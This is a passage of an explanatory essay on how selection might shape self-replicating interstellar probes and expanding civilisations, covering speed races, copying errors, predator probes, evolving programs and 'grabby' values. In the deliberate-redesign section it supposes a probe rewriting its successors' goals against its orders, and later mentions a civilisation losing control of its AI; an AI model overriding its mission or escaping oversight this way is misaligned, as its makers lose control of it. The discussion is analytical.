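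On arrival, each probe builds another swarm and launches it at all the stars in its galaxy almost simultaneously. Nearly every star is then within two or three generations of home. Armstrong and Sandberg offer this as a direct reply to Hanson, since colonies would have far less opportunity to evolve towards reckless expansion.

Even a moderate handicap produces a very large difference over many generations. A lineage that loses 10 per cent of its seeds in each generation has 81 per cent as many colonies as its rivals after two generations. After the 333 hops in the worked example from Hanson's model, it would have less than a quadrillionth as many.

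Some extra generations might be worthwhile, because the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. *Space races* reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light would get 86 per cent further if it stopped every billion years to accelerate again. At 0.8c the gain is 60 per cent, and faster probes gain less. Such a journey would still involve perhaps tens of stops, compared with hundreds of millions of hops between neighbouring stars.

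Because there are so few generations, the outcome depends mostly on who launches first and what they launch with. This is closer to founder selection than to sorting at a leading edge.

### The price of speed near the speed of light

The energy needed to launch a probe of mass m at speed v is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1 ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

As v approaches c, γ grows without limit, so each equal gain in speed takes more energy than the last. A probe needs about 6.1 times its rest-mass energy to reach 0.99c and about 21.4 times to reach 0.999c, which is three and a half times the energy for 0.9 per cent more speed.

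*Space races* turns this into a budget. Suppose that a civilisation makes a fraction f of its mass into probes and converts the rest perfectly into launch energy. Then γ is 1/f, and the speed is

v = c√(1 − f²)

The table shows how much later than a light signal the probes would reach a destination a billion light years away, ignoring the expansion of space.

| Share of mass converted into energy | Speed | Arrival after light |
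|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.866c | 155 million years |
| 90% | 0.995c | 5 million years |
| 99% | 0.99995c | 50,000 years |
| 99.9% | 0.9999995c | 500 years |

A civilisation that wants to reach distant galaxies reasonably soon has little reason to go beyond the second row, because doing so would save at most five million years out of a billion. But a small gain can be decisive for a civilisation that wants to beat a rival. At 0.99c, using 10 per cent more energy per probe gets it to that destination about 1.5 million years sooner.

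The even split between Locusts and Eudaimonians is therefore fragile. *Space races* considers two groups that start together and know each other's plans. The richer group can send probes of the same mass to the same targets slightly faster, and so take every target. Random variation may swamp the effect of a trillionth of extra cargo, but it would not swamp the effect of a 10 per cent difference in resources.

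The poorer group could aim fewer, faster probes at a few good targets, preferably in secret. It could also claim nearby resources before making its long flight. In one example, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources leaves at 0.83c for a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. Its poorer rival can reach only 0.55c and would take 361 years, but if it first gathers material from nearby space, it can arrive after 214 years. The richer group could do the same, so the strategy works only against a careless opponent.

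A race for speed would probably end at a physical limit, because interstellar gas hits a fast probe like a beam of radiation and heats it. A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at a Lorentz factor (γ) of about 12, and a thin metre-long cylinder at about 96. Dust sets another limit, though heavier shielding can raise it.

Expansion takes little energy compared with the resources it could gain. According to *Space races*, one solar system's mass could launch probes at a γ of 3.7 to all of the roughly 10²² stars in the reachable universe. The paper's formula gives about 54,000 tonnes of probes per star, although the paper itself states a tenth of that, apparently because of an arithmetic slip. At a γ of 100 million, where even the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang becomes an obstacle, the civilisation would have to gather resources from a region only 464 times as wide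 as it needs for a γ of 2. That might mean a hundred million solar systems, or one star in every 100 trillion within reach.

### Would rivals still burn most of the universe?

Once both sides fly at the speed limit, they can still compete by sending more probes. *Space races* compares these extra probes to lottery tickets and accepts that sending them could use up any amount of resources.

In a recent online exchange, the cryptographer Wei Dai described a simple model of such a contest. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns an amount c of what it owns, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they burned. Player A ends up with

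0.5 − c(A) + c(A) ÷ [c(A) + c(B)]

When the two players each burn 0.25, neither can do better by changing only its own choice. They burn half of the first galaxy between them, split the second evenly, and finish with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to burn almost nothing, they would have had 1 each. The share burned rises with the number of rivals, and by the same reasoning ten equal players would burn 90 per cent of the first galaxy.

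The result depends on how much territory is at stake in each contest. If the prize were a thousand galaxies, both players would burn everything they had, but this would use up only one galaxy out of 1,001. If they competed for one galaxy at a time, and used each to fight for the next, they could burn about half of everything except the last galaxy. Direct launches resemble the single large contest, and Hanson's short hops resemble the series of small ones.

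Others in the exchange doubted that a race would be so wasteful. One thought that a tiny fraction of resources could send an enormous number of probes at nearly the maximum speed, so burning more would not help. Another pointed out that most matter lies between the starting point and the furthest galaxies, and that the frontier would be far away by the time colonies in between started to collect much energy. Dai replied that this might not hold if direct flights were practical only to fairly near galaxies and colonies could convert stars to energy quickly, perhaps with small black holes. Colonies in the middle would then have both the fuel and new targets within range.

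Another participant once thought Hanson was probably right about the waste, but after looking into it put the chance that he was right at about 30 per cent. Hanson's papers never estimate what fraction of resources a race would destroy, and the participant thought the papers were compatible with a fraction below a millionth. That is plausible if the settlers use only starlight. In the 100,000 years that light takes to cross the Milky Way, a star like the Sun radiates less than one part in a hundred million of the energy contained in its mass.

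*Relativistic Colonization*, a blog post that responds to Armstrong and Sandberg, describes a more destructive race, in which probes gather matter and copy themselves without stopping. They reach a whole galaxy at once instead of landing in one place and spreading out. A direct probe launched 10,000 years earlier could spread at most 10,000 light years from its landing point before the fast probes caught up, and the Milky Way is 100,000 light years wide. To use stationary matter, the fast probes must accelerate some of it and throw the rest backwards, leaving it hard for later arrivals to use. The post concludes that such a race could burn much of the universe's resources as rocket fuel.

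Commenters objected that collecting matter at that speed would take a huge amount of energy or slow the probes down. Detours to collect fuel also delay a probe. One flying at 0.999c makes no faster progress than one flying straight at 0.99c if it zigzags at about eight degrees to the direct line. The post's author replied that probes might still average more than 0.9c by stopping rarely. They would then compete to make fewer stops, and there would be less to burn.

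### Defence, threats and forbidden means

Shulman's argument also assumes that Eudaimonians can keep the systems they claim while they build. *Space races* makes the same assumption, on the grounds that an owner could destroy a system's resources before an invader got them, leaving the invader with a loss. This would deter a rival that wanted to use the resources, but it might not deter Locusts, who would count the ruined system as new territory.

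Shulman accepted that the need for defence could interfere with very long-term plans. A peaceful civilisation might save its energy for trillions of years, because the same energy could do more computation once the universe was colder. A civilisation that feared invasion might have to use its energy straight away. *Space races* cites an estimate that using resources too early could reduce what they achieve by a factor of 10³⁰. Eudaimonians could therefore hold half the universe and still lose most of its potential value.

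Some goals rule out harmful methods. Eudaimonians might refuse to dismantle inhabited planets or destroy a rival's probes in flight. Over two generations, they could tolerate having 10 per cent fewer successful seeds as a result. But if their restraint reduced the energy behind each probe by 10 per cent, they could lose every galaxy that the Locusts also aimed for.

Threats are another method they may be unable to copy. Dai's exchange began with a game in which player A can press a button, surrender, or pass the button to player B, who then has the same options. If A presses it, there is a 60 per cent chance that A wins and a 40 per cent chance that both players lose. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning. A values its own victory at 3, B's at 2 and mutual loss at 0. B also values its own victory at 3, but values A's at 0.

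B would press, because 60 per cent of 3 is 1.8, while passing gives only 1.5. A can predict this, so passing is worth only 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. Both players started with equal chances, but A is in a weaker position because it minds the disaster more than B does.

The result would be different against true Locusts. A surrenders only if it values B's victory at more than 1.8, which is 60 per cent of the value it places on its own victory. Eudaimonians would see little or no value in a universe full of Locusts, so they would press. They are more likely to surrender to a rival whose goals they find tolerable.

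### Suffering along the way

A Eudaimonian plan could cause a lot of suffering before it produced any happiness. Another reader of Shulman's argument asked whether the probes might be sentient, in which case each one that ran out of energy would experience something like starvation. In the worked example from Hanson's model, 19 of every 20 seeds fail.

Shulman answered that probes would consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation. The reader agreed, and added that a probe would be on standby for most of the flight, but still wondered how sentient its control systems might be. Even if those systems had terrible experiences, Shulman expected the resources that Eudaimonians later devoted to good lives to outweigh them. The reader partly accepted this. Shulman's argument is less reassuring if later happiness can't compensate for suffering, or if the Eudaimonians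 never stop racing.

Caleb Peppiatt, a philosopher and AI governance researcher, argues in *The Case Against the Stars* (2026) that nobody should start effectively irreversible colonisation until someone has demonstrated robust safeguards against suffering. His examples of irreversible steps include sending out von Neumann probes and founding independent colonies that can expand further.

Eudaimonians who followed this advice would start late, and the Locusts would take the nearest stars. Over longer distances, the Eudaimonians could catch up by travelling slightly faster. *Space races* calculates that over a billion light years, a gain of one part in a billion in speed makes up for a year's delay. To make up for a thousand years, a probe flying at 0.99c would need about 0.006 per cent more launch energy. This works only if the Locusts don't use the same extra energy and neither side has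 reached the speed limit. At that limit, the Locusts would keep their thousand-year lead at any distance.

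## Self-replicating probes: copying errors and their effects

Shulman's Eudaimonians can match the Locusts only if a very long line of machines passes on a goal that none of them acts on until the expansion is over. He expected digital copying to be accurate enough for this, but that accuracy would also leave little variation for selection to act on. Sagan and Newman, by contrast, argued in 1983 that copying errors might produce a probe that turned the whole galaxy into more probes, and that prudent civilisations would therefore refuse to build self-replicating probes.

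Simulations of spreading probes often leave out copying errors. In *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, Nicholson and Forgan (2013) simulated probes exploring a box of 200,000 stars and assumed that every new probe was an exact copy of its parent.

### How a probe copies itself

A probe that lands on an asteroid has to mine and refine material, make tools, use the tools to make parts, and assemble the parts into a new probe. Von Neumann worked out the logic of self-replication. The machine carries a description of itself, which it follows to build a new machine. It then copies the description into that machine without acting on it.

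| Where a change enters | Example | What later generations inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Stored description | A flipped bit alters the planned launch date | The altered description, unless a check catches it |
| Manufacture | A worn lathe cuts parts slightly too wide | The same description as before, but perhaps a worse lathe |
| Deliberate redesign | A probe works out a better engine and rewrites the plans | The new plans |

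Von Neumann required a self-reproducing machine to be able to pass on mutations. But *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) points out that nothing in his own design would cause a mutation, so the machine would never evolve, although it could in principle.

The effect of a copying error depends on where it falls. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) started with a 1,791-byte program that trains a small language model to reproduce the program's text. The computer then runs the model's output, and errors in that output are the mutations. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of 20 offspring were exact copies, and every error in the others was fatal. One error, for example, made the program save the new model under the wrong file name, so the next step couldn't find it.

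Hintze then added about a thousand bytes of comments, which a computer ignores when it runs a program. In one offspring, the word "ever" in a comment became "evs.". The change did no harm, and all 20 of that program's offspring inherited it. For a change like this to become more common at a leading edge, it would also have to help its carriers settle new territory.

### Probes that prey on other probes

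In 2005, Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that mutation might turn some probes into predators. A mutant that took other probes apart would get refined metal and finished parts, so it could copy itself with less effort than one that mined asteroids. Such mutants might stop exploring and hunt the probes that still explored. Chyba and Hand thought this could explain why nobody has seen alien probes in our solar system, which is part of the Fermi paradox.

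Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, replied that predators can't catch an expanding front of probes because they fly no faster than their prey and also have to stop to copy themselves. A predator that stopped less often could gain on the probes ahead of it, but only in one direction, while its prey spread in all directions. Predators that arise east of the home star, for example, can't catch the probes heading west before the probes reach the edge of the galaxy.

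Predators might still leave a "shadow", a region beyond them that no explorer reaches. If enough of them arose independently on all sides, they could enclose the whole expansion. Wiley doubted that mutations would be frequent enough for this. Filling the galaxy takes about 100 billion copies, one for each star. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. Nicholson and Forgan object that a probe isn't comparable to one cell, because it contains many cell-like components and complex software. More than 100,000 such components per probe would cancel the advantage Wiley claims.

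Even if predators never reach the edge, they could strengthen selection there for leaving early. Explorers that stay where they have landed are easy prey once predators arrive, while those that soon launch descendants put some of them out of reach.

### Probes that wear out

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, proposed that a line of probes could fail without a single bit of its stored plans changing. An inaccurate machine makes slightly inaccurate parts, the next machine consists of those parts, and its own products are worse again. Kowald gives a perfect probe a functional status, S, of 1, and lets S fall with each generation n:

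S(n) = qⁿ

The time a probe needs to copy itself rises as S approaches S_d, the level at which copying fails altogether:

T(n) = k ÷ (S(n) − S_d)

Kowald set q at 0.95, so that each copy works 5 per cent less well than its parent, and S_d at 0.1. With k at 425, the first copy takes 500 years to make. In the model, stars are 5 light years apart and probes fly at 0.01c, so each generation also spends 500 years in flight.

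Under these assumptions, S reaches 0.1 after about 45 generations, so the probes never get beyond 225 light years. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years but need another 114,000 years for the next 100. Perfect copies would cover all 225 light years in 45,000 years.

The limit depends almost entirely on the loss per copy, since the number of generations is ln(S_d) ÷ ln(q). If each copy lost 0.005 per cent instead of 5 per cent, the line would last about 46,000 generations and could travel 230,000 light years, more than twice the width of the Milky Way. These probes would take about 28 million years to cross 100,000 light years, compared with 20 million for perfect copies.

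Kowald accepts that such accuracy is possible. Living cells face the same problem, because ribosomes make all of a cell's proteins, including those in new ribosomes. If they are accurate enough, the error rate settles at a stable level instead of rising. But Kowald doubts that anyone would want a probe that accurate. Better quality control requires more equipment and slows copying, and engineers who live for a few thousand years at most would prefer quick results from nearby stars.

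That may be true of most engineers, but selection at the leading edge doesn't depend on what most of them want. Suppose one lineage spends 1,000 years on each copy, twice as long as Kowald's probes do at first, and copies without loss. Each hop takes it 1,500 years. Kowald's probes lead at first, but the careful lineage overtakes them after about 110 light years and reaches 200 light years about 83,000 years earlier. Over long distances, selection would favour accuracy over speed in copying, as long as somebody launched an accurate design.

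Kowald's model leaves out selection because it treats all probes of the same generation as equally worn. If each probe made several copies of varying quality, the better ones would found more of the next outposts, and the lineage would decay more slowly. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, think a replicator will probably become worn or damaged after a finite number of copies. This decay affects the individual but need not harm its lineage if it makes its descendants while it is still in good condition.

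### Do mutants replace their ancestors?

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested Chyba and Hand's proposal with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model predators and prey. He simulated a network of 500 stars and let predator and prey probes travel between neighbouring stars. Prey copied themselves until they reached a local limit. Predators multiplied by consuming prey and died out without them.

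In the main run, each star could support 20,000 prey. The two populations rose and fell with a period of about nine million years, and the swings gradually shrank. The equations imply that the populations end up at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators per star, so predation removes 95 per cent of the prey a star could support but leaves some at every star. When Forgan let prey multiply faster at some stars than at others, the oscillations continued. He concluded that predation doesn't explain why we see no probes.

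Forgan's predators depend on prey for all their material, as foxes depend on rabbits. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, thought this unrealistic, since a mutation that makes a probe eat other probes is unlikely also to stop it from mining. In their equations, x is the number of original probes and y the number of mutants:

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

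dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

Original probes multiply at a rate α, are eaten by mutants at a rate set by β, and turn into mutants at a rate B. Mutants gain from eating original probes at a rate set by δ, die at a rate γ, and use raw materials to multiply at a rate A. In the main example, α = 1, β = 0.5, B = 0.01, δ = 0.1, γ = 0.2 and A = 0.95.

The result depends on whether A exceeds γ. If it does, mutants keep increasing even when they have no other probes to eat. The original probes decline whenever y is greater than (α − B) ÷ β, which is 1.98 in the example. Once y passes that number it never falls back, so the original probes die out and the mutants spread through the galaxy in their place. Chen and colleagues got the same result with B set to zero, so a single mutation can be enough. With A set to zero, the populations oscillate or settle into a balance, much as in Forgan's model.

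These equations leave out geography, so they can't be used to predict which probes would hold the leading edge. The front-speed formula from the cane toad section, 2√(rD), gives a rough answer. On empty ground, the original probes grow at a rate of α − B, or 0.99, and the mutants at A − γ, or 0.75. If both disperse equally well, mutants advancing on their own would be about 13 per cent slower. The original probes would stay in front, as Wiley argued, while mutants took over everything behind them. To take the edge as well, mutants would need a further change that let them grow or travel faster, because empty ground has no other probes for them to eat.

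Chen and colleagues advise against programming probes to shut down once they have mutated too far to recognise their ancestors as their own kind. If the same system controlled both recognition and feeding, one mutation could change both, and might create predators that ate only the original probes. The total number of probes would then stop growing exponentially. This advice suits someone who wants as many probes as possible, but a civilisation that wanted its probes to pursue a particular goal might prefer a smaller population to one made up of mutants.

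### Keeping copies exact

The engineer Alex Ellery argues in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that good design could prevent both decay and predation. Error-correcting codes would protect the stored plans, precise measurement and calibration would keep manufacturing accurate, and a built-in limit on the number of generations would restrain any lineage that went wrong.

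The simplest error-correcting code stores each bit three times and reads it by majority vote. Suppose each stored bit has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong when a probe copies its plans. An uncorrected plan of a million bits would contain about 1,000 errors. With three copies, the probe misreads a bit only if at least two of the three are wrong, which happens about three times in a million, so the plan would contain about three errors. With five copies, the expected number falls to 0.01. If every probe corrects its plans before passing them on, errors don't build up from one generation to the next.

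This sort of redundancy takes little material. With 25 copies of each bit, 100 billion probes could each receive an exabyte of plans, and the chance of a wrong bit in any of them would be about 0.4 per cent. Stored in DNA, each probe's 25 copies would weigh about a fifth of a gram. The calculation assumes that errors strike each copy independently, so it doesn't cover a faulty voting circuit or a burst of radiation that damages every copy at once. Wiley also suggests a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole plan. A new probe would not start up if its plan gave the wrong number.

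Codes matter most for information that a probe doesn't use during the expansion. An error in the engine design tends to end the lineage that carries it. An error in the Eudaimonians' instructions for creating happy lives would have no effect during the expansion, so selection wouldn't remove it. One of Hintze's lineages carried 100 facts that made no difference to its success. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines containing those facts had changed, and the program could answer only 84 of the 100 questions about them.

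A limit on generations is harder to protect, because selection would favour probes that escaped it. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, studied counters modelled on telomeres, the caps on DNA that shorten each time a cell divides, and found them vulnerable to runaway growth like that of cancer. Suppose stars are 5 light years apart and every probe's line ends after 50 generations. Reaching all the stars within the resulting range of 250 light years takes about half a million copies. If the counter fails once in a million copies, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one probe loses its limit. If that probe is near the edge, its descendants will eventually be the only probes still expanding. Storing the counter redundantly would reduce the risk, as redundancy does for the plans.

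### Deliberate redesign

An error-correcting code can repair copying errors in a probe's plans, but it can't stop the probe from writing new plans and encoding them correctly. Suppose a probe has orders to study each star and move on, but after 10,000 years it decides it should claim the stars instead. If it can rewrite its successors' goals, it can give them 25 flawless copies of the new goals, which the code will protect as well as it protected the originals.

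Kowald assumes that probes never change their minds or question their mission. That is plausible for a simple machine, but less so for the probes Wiley has in mind, which would be at least as intelligent as humans and would notice if one of their offspring was dangerously abnormal. Wiley suggests that we shouldn't expect probes to fail in a way that we can't imagine a group of brilliant and wise humans failing. This test counts against accidental "cancers", but it gives us more reason to expect probes to revise their mission deliberately, since wise people sometimes change their minds.

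Wiley also expects colonies to change their minds about expanding. In 1998, Geoffrey Landis had modelled a wave in which each new colony had a one in three chance of wanting to found others. The wave eventually stopped because colonies that didn't want to expand surrounded those that did. Wiley repeated the simulation and gave every colony a 1 per cent chance of switching its attitude at each step. Sooner or later some colony on the outside always started expanding again, and the settlers could reach every site. But new colonies in this simulation didn't inherit their attitude from the colony that founded them, so the settlers didn't become any keener to expand as the wave continued.

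Intelligence could also make goals more stable. An intelligent probe has a reason to keep its goals, because successors with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones. Designers might also choose to keep the goals fixed. Neither reason for stable goals would discourage a probe from improving its engines, shielding or launch schedule. Redesign could therefore produce large inherited differences in how fast lineages spread while their goals stayed the same. A single redesign could combine improvements that random errors would take many generations to bring together.

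### Evolving computer programs

Nobody has built a self-replicating probe, but researchers have watched self-copying programs evolve for more than thirty years. The ecologist Thomas Ray created the best-known example, Tierra, around 1990. It is a simulated computer in which short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Ray started with hand-written programs that could already replicate, as *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* (1995) explains. Random bit flips during copying caused mutations, according to *Tierra*, a set of Stanford course notes. A "reaper" made room by removing the oldest or most defective programs, Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger in 1992.

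Ray's first program was 80 instructions long. Its descendants became shorter, because a shorter program takes less time to copy, and some had only 22 instructions. Others became parasites, which had lost the instructions for copying and used a neighbour's instead. Some of the neighbours then evolved resistance. Predatory probes are therefore not far-fetched, but Tierra's parasites shared a memory with their hosts, whereas probes would be light years apart.

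Ray later linked many computers into a network so that programs could migrate between them. The ancestor program rated each machine by its processor speed divided by the number of cells already living there, and sent each daughter to the best machine it had found (Ray 1997). To keep small, fast programs that only reproduced locally from taking over, Ray added an event, described in *The Apocalypse*, that occasionally killed every organism on a machine. Only lineages that migrated could survive, which makes this one of the most direct experiments on selection for spread.

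The programs kept migrating but lost the ability to choose where to go. At first they worked through their list of machines in order, and later they picked addresses at random. The ancestor had several types of cell, including some for sensing, but Ray reports that evolution left only one type in each of these runs. However, a New York Times report, *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment*, says that a programmer working with Ray then found bugs in the sensing code, and that more complex organisms began to evolve as soon as a corrected test started. The first runs are therefore poor evidence that sensing is useless to a migrant, but they do show that careful choice isn't necessary when migrating is easy and staying is fatal. A probe that picked stars at random would lose much more from a bad choice.

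Fast copying is not always an advantage. In one of Hintze's experiments, a hundred programs each had the same computing budget and used whatever was left after training to produce offspring. The share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent in 16 generations, mostly because of two mutations that improved training. In another, Hintze chose parents only by how quickly they replicated. A mutant that barely trained its model became the parent of 99 of the next 100 programs, but none of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out. Probes that launched quickly but arrived unable to copy themselves would also die out.

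Selection can also reduce the variation it needs. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) found that populations evolved towards compact programs, which tolerate copying errors better. Hintze's programs contained a line whose function was to mutate their offspring. In twelve populations, a mutation turned most of that line into a comment, and the programs made perfect copies from then on. These copies took over because none of their offspring carried a fatal error. If probes did the same, they would keep whatever goals and habits they had at that point.

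### How far the comparison goes

Like probes, these programs carry a description that they both run and copy, and they can pass on changes to it. But a program doesn't mine metal or build its own computer, so it can't decay in the way Kowald describes. The researchers also made sure that errors occurred because they wanted evolution, whereas probe engineers would probably try to prevent errors. And none of these programs could think about its goals or redesign its successors to serve those goals better.

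Where variation occurs in a program may matter more than how much there is. Hintze gave some programs a second task, controlling a simulated agent that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. One lineage varied only the 64 letters that controlled the agent, about four per offspring, and left most of its copying code unchanged. It reached a perfect score in 107 steps, with 20 offspring at each step. In a different design, where mutations could affect any part of the program, none of 400 populations came close to a perfect score in up to 5,000 generations, because most changes that had any effect broke the copying code.

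Engineers could build something like the successful lineage without meaning to start an evolutionary process. Settings that work near home might not suit a distant star, so engineers could sensibly let each probe adjust its launch schedule or mining methods by trial and error and pass the results to its copies. Codes would protect everything else. A wave that crossed the galaxy in short hops would go through far more generations than the successful lineage needed. Selection would then favour the settings that spread probes fastest, even if the original goals were still copied perfectly.

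## Rival civilisations: which would hold the most territory

Civilisations that arise on separate planets have no common ancestor, so copying errors or redesign in one cannot change what another wants. They could still end up with very different amounts of territory, depending on how fast they expand, when they start and what they want.

### How much speed matters

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which all expand at the same speed, visibly change the territory they control and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. When two meet, they stop at the border between them. Hanson and colleagues estimate that they already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. The project's website, Grabby Aliens,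 gives their frequency as roughly one per million galaxies.

In the model, all civilisations expand at the same speed, so the territory each one holds depends only on when and where it and its neighbours began. If one civilisation instead expanded at 90 per cent of another's speed, and nothing obstructed either of them, it would fill 0.9³, or 73 per cent, of the volume the other filled in the same time. The faster one would then hold 58 per cent of their combined territory. Borders reduce this advantage. If the two start at the same time and expand towards each other, the faster one covers only 52.6 per cent of the distance between them before they meet. A slow civilisation surrounded by faster ones would keep up to 85 per cent of the territory it would have held at their speed.

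Starting early probably matters more than speed. If the two homes are a billion light years apart and both civilisations travel at nearly the speed of light, a head start of 53 million years moves the border as far as the 10 per cent difference in speed did. Head starts could be much longer. Hanson and colleagues assume that a grabby civilisation can arise only after several "hard steps", evolutionary changes so unlikely that most planets never complete them. The chance of completing n hard steps by time T rises in proportion to Tⁿ, and their middle estimate of n for a large region of space is 6. With that estimate, if no neighbour took them over first, half of the regions that would produce a grabby civilisation by today, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, would have done so more than 1.5 billion years ago. The earliest civilisations would therefore do best whatever their traits, as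 the earliest immigrants to Quebec did.

The advantage of speed may disappear. The physicist S. Jay Olson, who modelled this kind of expansion before Hanson and colleagues did, argues that technologically mature civilisations will all quickly discover the same practical speed limit. Those that want as many resources as possible will then travel close to it, and only those that choose to go slower will lose territory.

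### Buhler's thesis about grabby values

In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023), Jim Buhler argues that some values encourage expansion more than others, so, all else being equal, the more expansionist values should be more common among the civilisations or AI systems with the most territory. For example, an agent that values spreading for its own sake will probably colonise more than one that dislikes causing "space pollution".

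Buhler separates selection within a civilisation from selection between civilisations. If a civilisation fixes its values before competition can change them (an early value lock-in), only selection between civilisations remains. Otherwise, he expects selection within civilisations to matter far more, because it has many more opportunities to act. The worked example from Hanson's 1998 model supports this view, since the frontier goes through 333 rounds of selection in 10,000 light years, whereas rival civilisations divide up the universe once. If the faster civilisation's advantage in volume could be repeated for ten rounds, its kind would hold 96 per cent of the territory, instead of 58 per cent after one.

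Buhler considers the thesis trivially true but is unsure how large the effect would be. He thinks advanced AI could make selection within a civilisation faster and stronger. He also expects competition to end the unusual freedom many people now have to value almost anything and still survive. The effect might be small if agents with very different goals all colonise space first and pursue their goals afterwards, as Shulman's Eudaimonians do. Buhler calls this the convergent preemptive colonisation argument. He finds it a better reason for doubt than the claim that advanced civilisations will converge on moral truth, because he sees no reason why true values should also be the most competitive.

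One commenter thought selection between civilisations was extremely weak and selection within them fairly weak. Strong selection needs many different agents competing for a long time. The people now trying to control artificial general intelligence (AGI) seem only somewhat grabbier than average, and a government takeover of the AGI projects could reverse even that difference.

Buhler replied that the race to settle space hasn't started. He imagined "pure grabbers" competing with "safe grabbers", who want to expand only if they can do it safely. If the two groups race separately, he expects the pure grabbers to win. If the safe grabbers join the other group to make its expansion safer, they slow it down, and eventually only those who don't push hard for safety remain. This assumes that precautions slow expansion more than the failures they prevent would. The programs that Hintze selected only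 for quick replication died out because their offspring couldn't reproduce, and hasty settlers could fail in a similar way.

Another commenter thought the strength of selection between civilisations depended mainly on propulsion. If small black holes could power ships, slightly grabby civilisations would travel almost as fast as extremely grabby ones.

A civilisation's values might also matter if they rule out a technology it needs to reach technological maturity. A third commenter compared maturity to the summit of a mountain. If there are many routes up, a civilisation that objects to one can take another. But if every route requires a civilisation to cover half its planets with computer chips, those that can't accept this will never reach the top, and others will conquer them. The surviving civilisations would be those that accept the chips, whether or not they value expansion.

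AI could also weaken the link between a civilisation's history and its goals. If a civilisation loses control of its AI, the AI may pursue goals that evolution and culture never selected. One reader thought this would undo some of the earlier selection. It would also increase the variation between civilisations that selection can act on.

### Would concern about suffering be a handicap?

In a follow-up post in July 2023, Buhler argued that selection would work specifically against concern about suffering. He compared people who value happiness but also want to prevent suffering with people who value happiness and don't care about suffering. Suppose that expanding at full speed causes three units of suffering for every ten units of value. The first group has to weigh the suffering against the value and may spend time and resources reducing it, while the second group can expand without doing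 either.

Buhler argued that the first group couldn't always expand now and prevent suffering later. It would have to prepare for conflicts before meeting rivals. If the expansion itself used computations that could suffer, the suffering would happen along the way. The group would also have more to fear from its goals changing or being corrupted, because a project to create happy minds could go slightly wrong and create miserable ones. Finally, people today who worry about suffering are often sceptical of colonising space at all.

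How much the delay matters depends on how far away the rivals are. If the nearest rival civilisation is a billion light years away, a thousand-year delay for precautions moves the eventual border by 500 light years, or a millionth of the distance to it. Within a civilisation, the same delay could let less careful members claim all the nearby stars. Buhler's argument is therefore much stronger for selection within a civilisation, unless the precautions slow every stage of the expansion.

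Several readers disagreed with the conclusion. One cited the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that creating knowledge over the long term requires tolerance, respect for the truth and openness to criticism. Without these, a society would accumulate errors and fail to solve the problems of expansion. The same traits would also lead it to make moral progress. This is a good reason to expect successful civilisations to correct their engineering mistakes, but it is less clear that they would come to care about suffering. Another reader pointed out that religious people put a lot of effort into things that don't directly help them survive, yet still seem to have more children. A value that looks like a disadvantage can be a net benefit, for example by helping people cooperate.

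A third reader suggested that agents who most wanted to prevent suffering might trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy everything it reached and no rival could stop. Buhler hadn't considered this carefully, but thought selection for such behaviour was much less straightforward. Vacuum decay would keep territory from others, but no one would hold that territory.

Buhler also concluded that if grabby humans and grabby aliens would end up with similar values, it matters less which of them settles our part of the universe, so preventing human extinction becomes less important. One commenter replied that this requires selection strong enough to bring very different starting values close together, which nobody has shown. In *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, Buhler argues that research could narrow down what aliens want. A reader answered that the question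 matters little in practice now, since an artificial superintelligence descended from humanity would be far better at predicting alien values.

### Races that come before settlement

In 2025, the researcher Maxime Riché reviewed the selection that happens before a civilisation leaves its planet. He defined the people who shape its expansion as the smallest group whose characteristics would give 80 per cent of the predictive power available from studying the whole civilisation. On Earth, he thought this group might be the ten most influential people in AI, or the top 10,000 if power was less concentrated.

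Riché described these people as the winners of a series of competitions, first between kinds of biochemistry, then between planets, species, regions, political systems and companies, and finally between individuals seeking influence over the first superintelligent AI. He expected winners in different civilisations to share traits such as intelligence, an ability to work in teams and, in many cases, a desire for power or status. Evolution might also produce similar forms of cooperation on many planets, because helping relatives and returning favours solve problems that any social species faces.

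The winners of these races would be keener on expansion than the losers only if keenness had helped in at least one race, or was correlated with something that did. This would be true even if each of the seven races eliminated three quarters of the contenders, leaving only one in 16,384. Riché also listed ways a civilisation might fail before it settled space, such as nuclear war and climate change, and several of them would remove civilisations that cooperate badly. Ambitious individuals could therefore come to power in societies that are unusually good at cooperation.

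Riché concluded that the values of alien civilisations are probably more constrained than people assume. He thought we should expect them to produce about as much value as a human civilisation would, unless there is strong evidence that humanity is unusual. However, he said his review left out the arguments against this similarity. Much of his conclusion comes from ignorance about how any civilisation would use its resources, which is a weak reason to expect the same outcome from all of them.

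### Could survival select for restraint?

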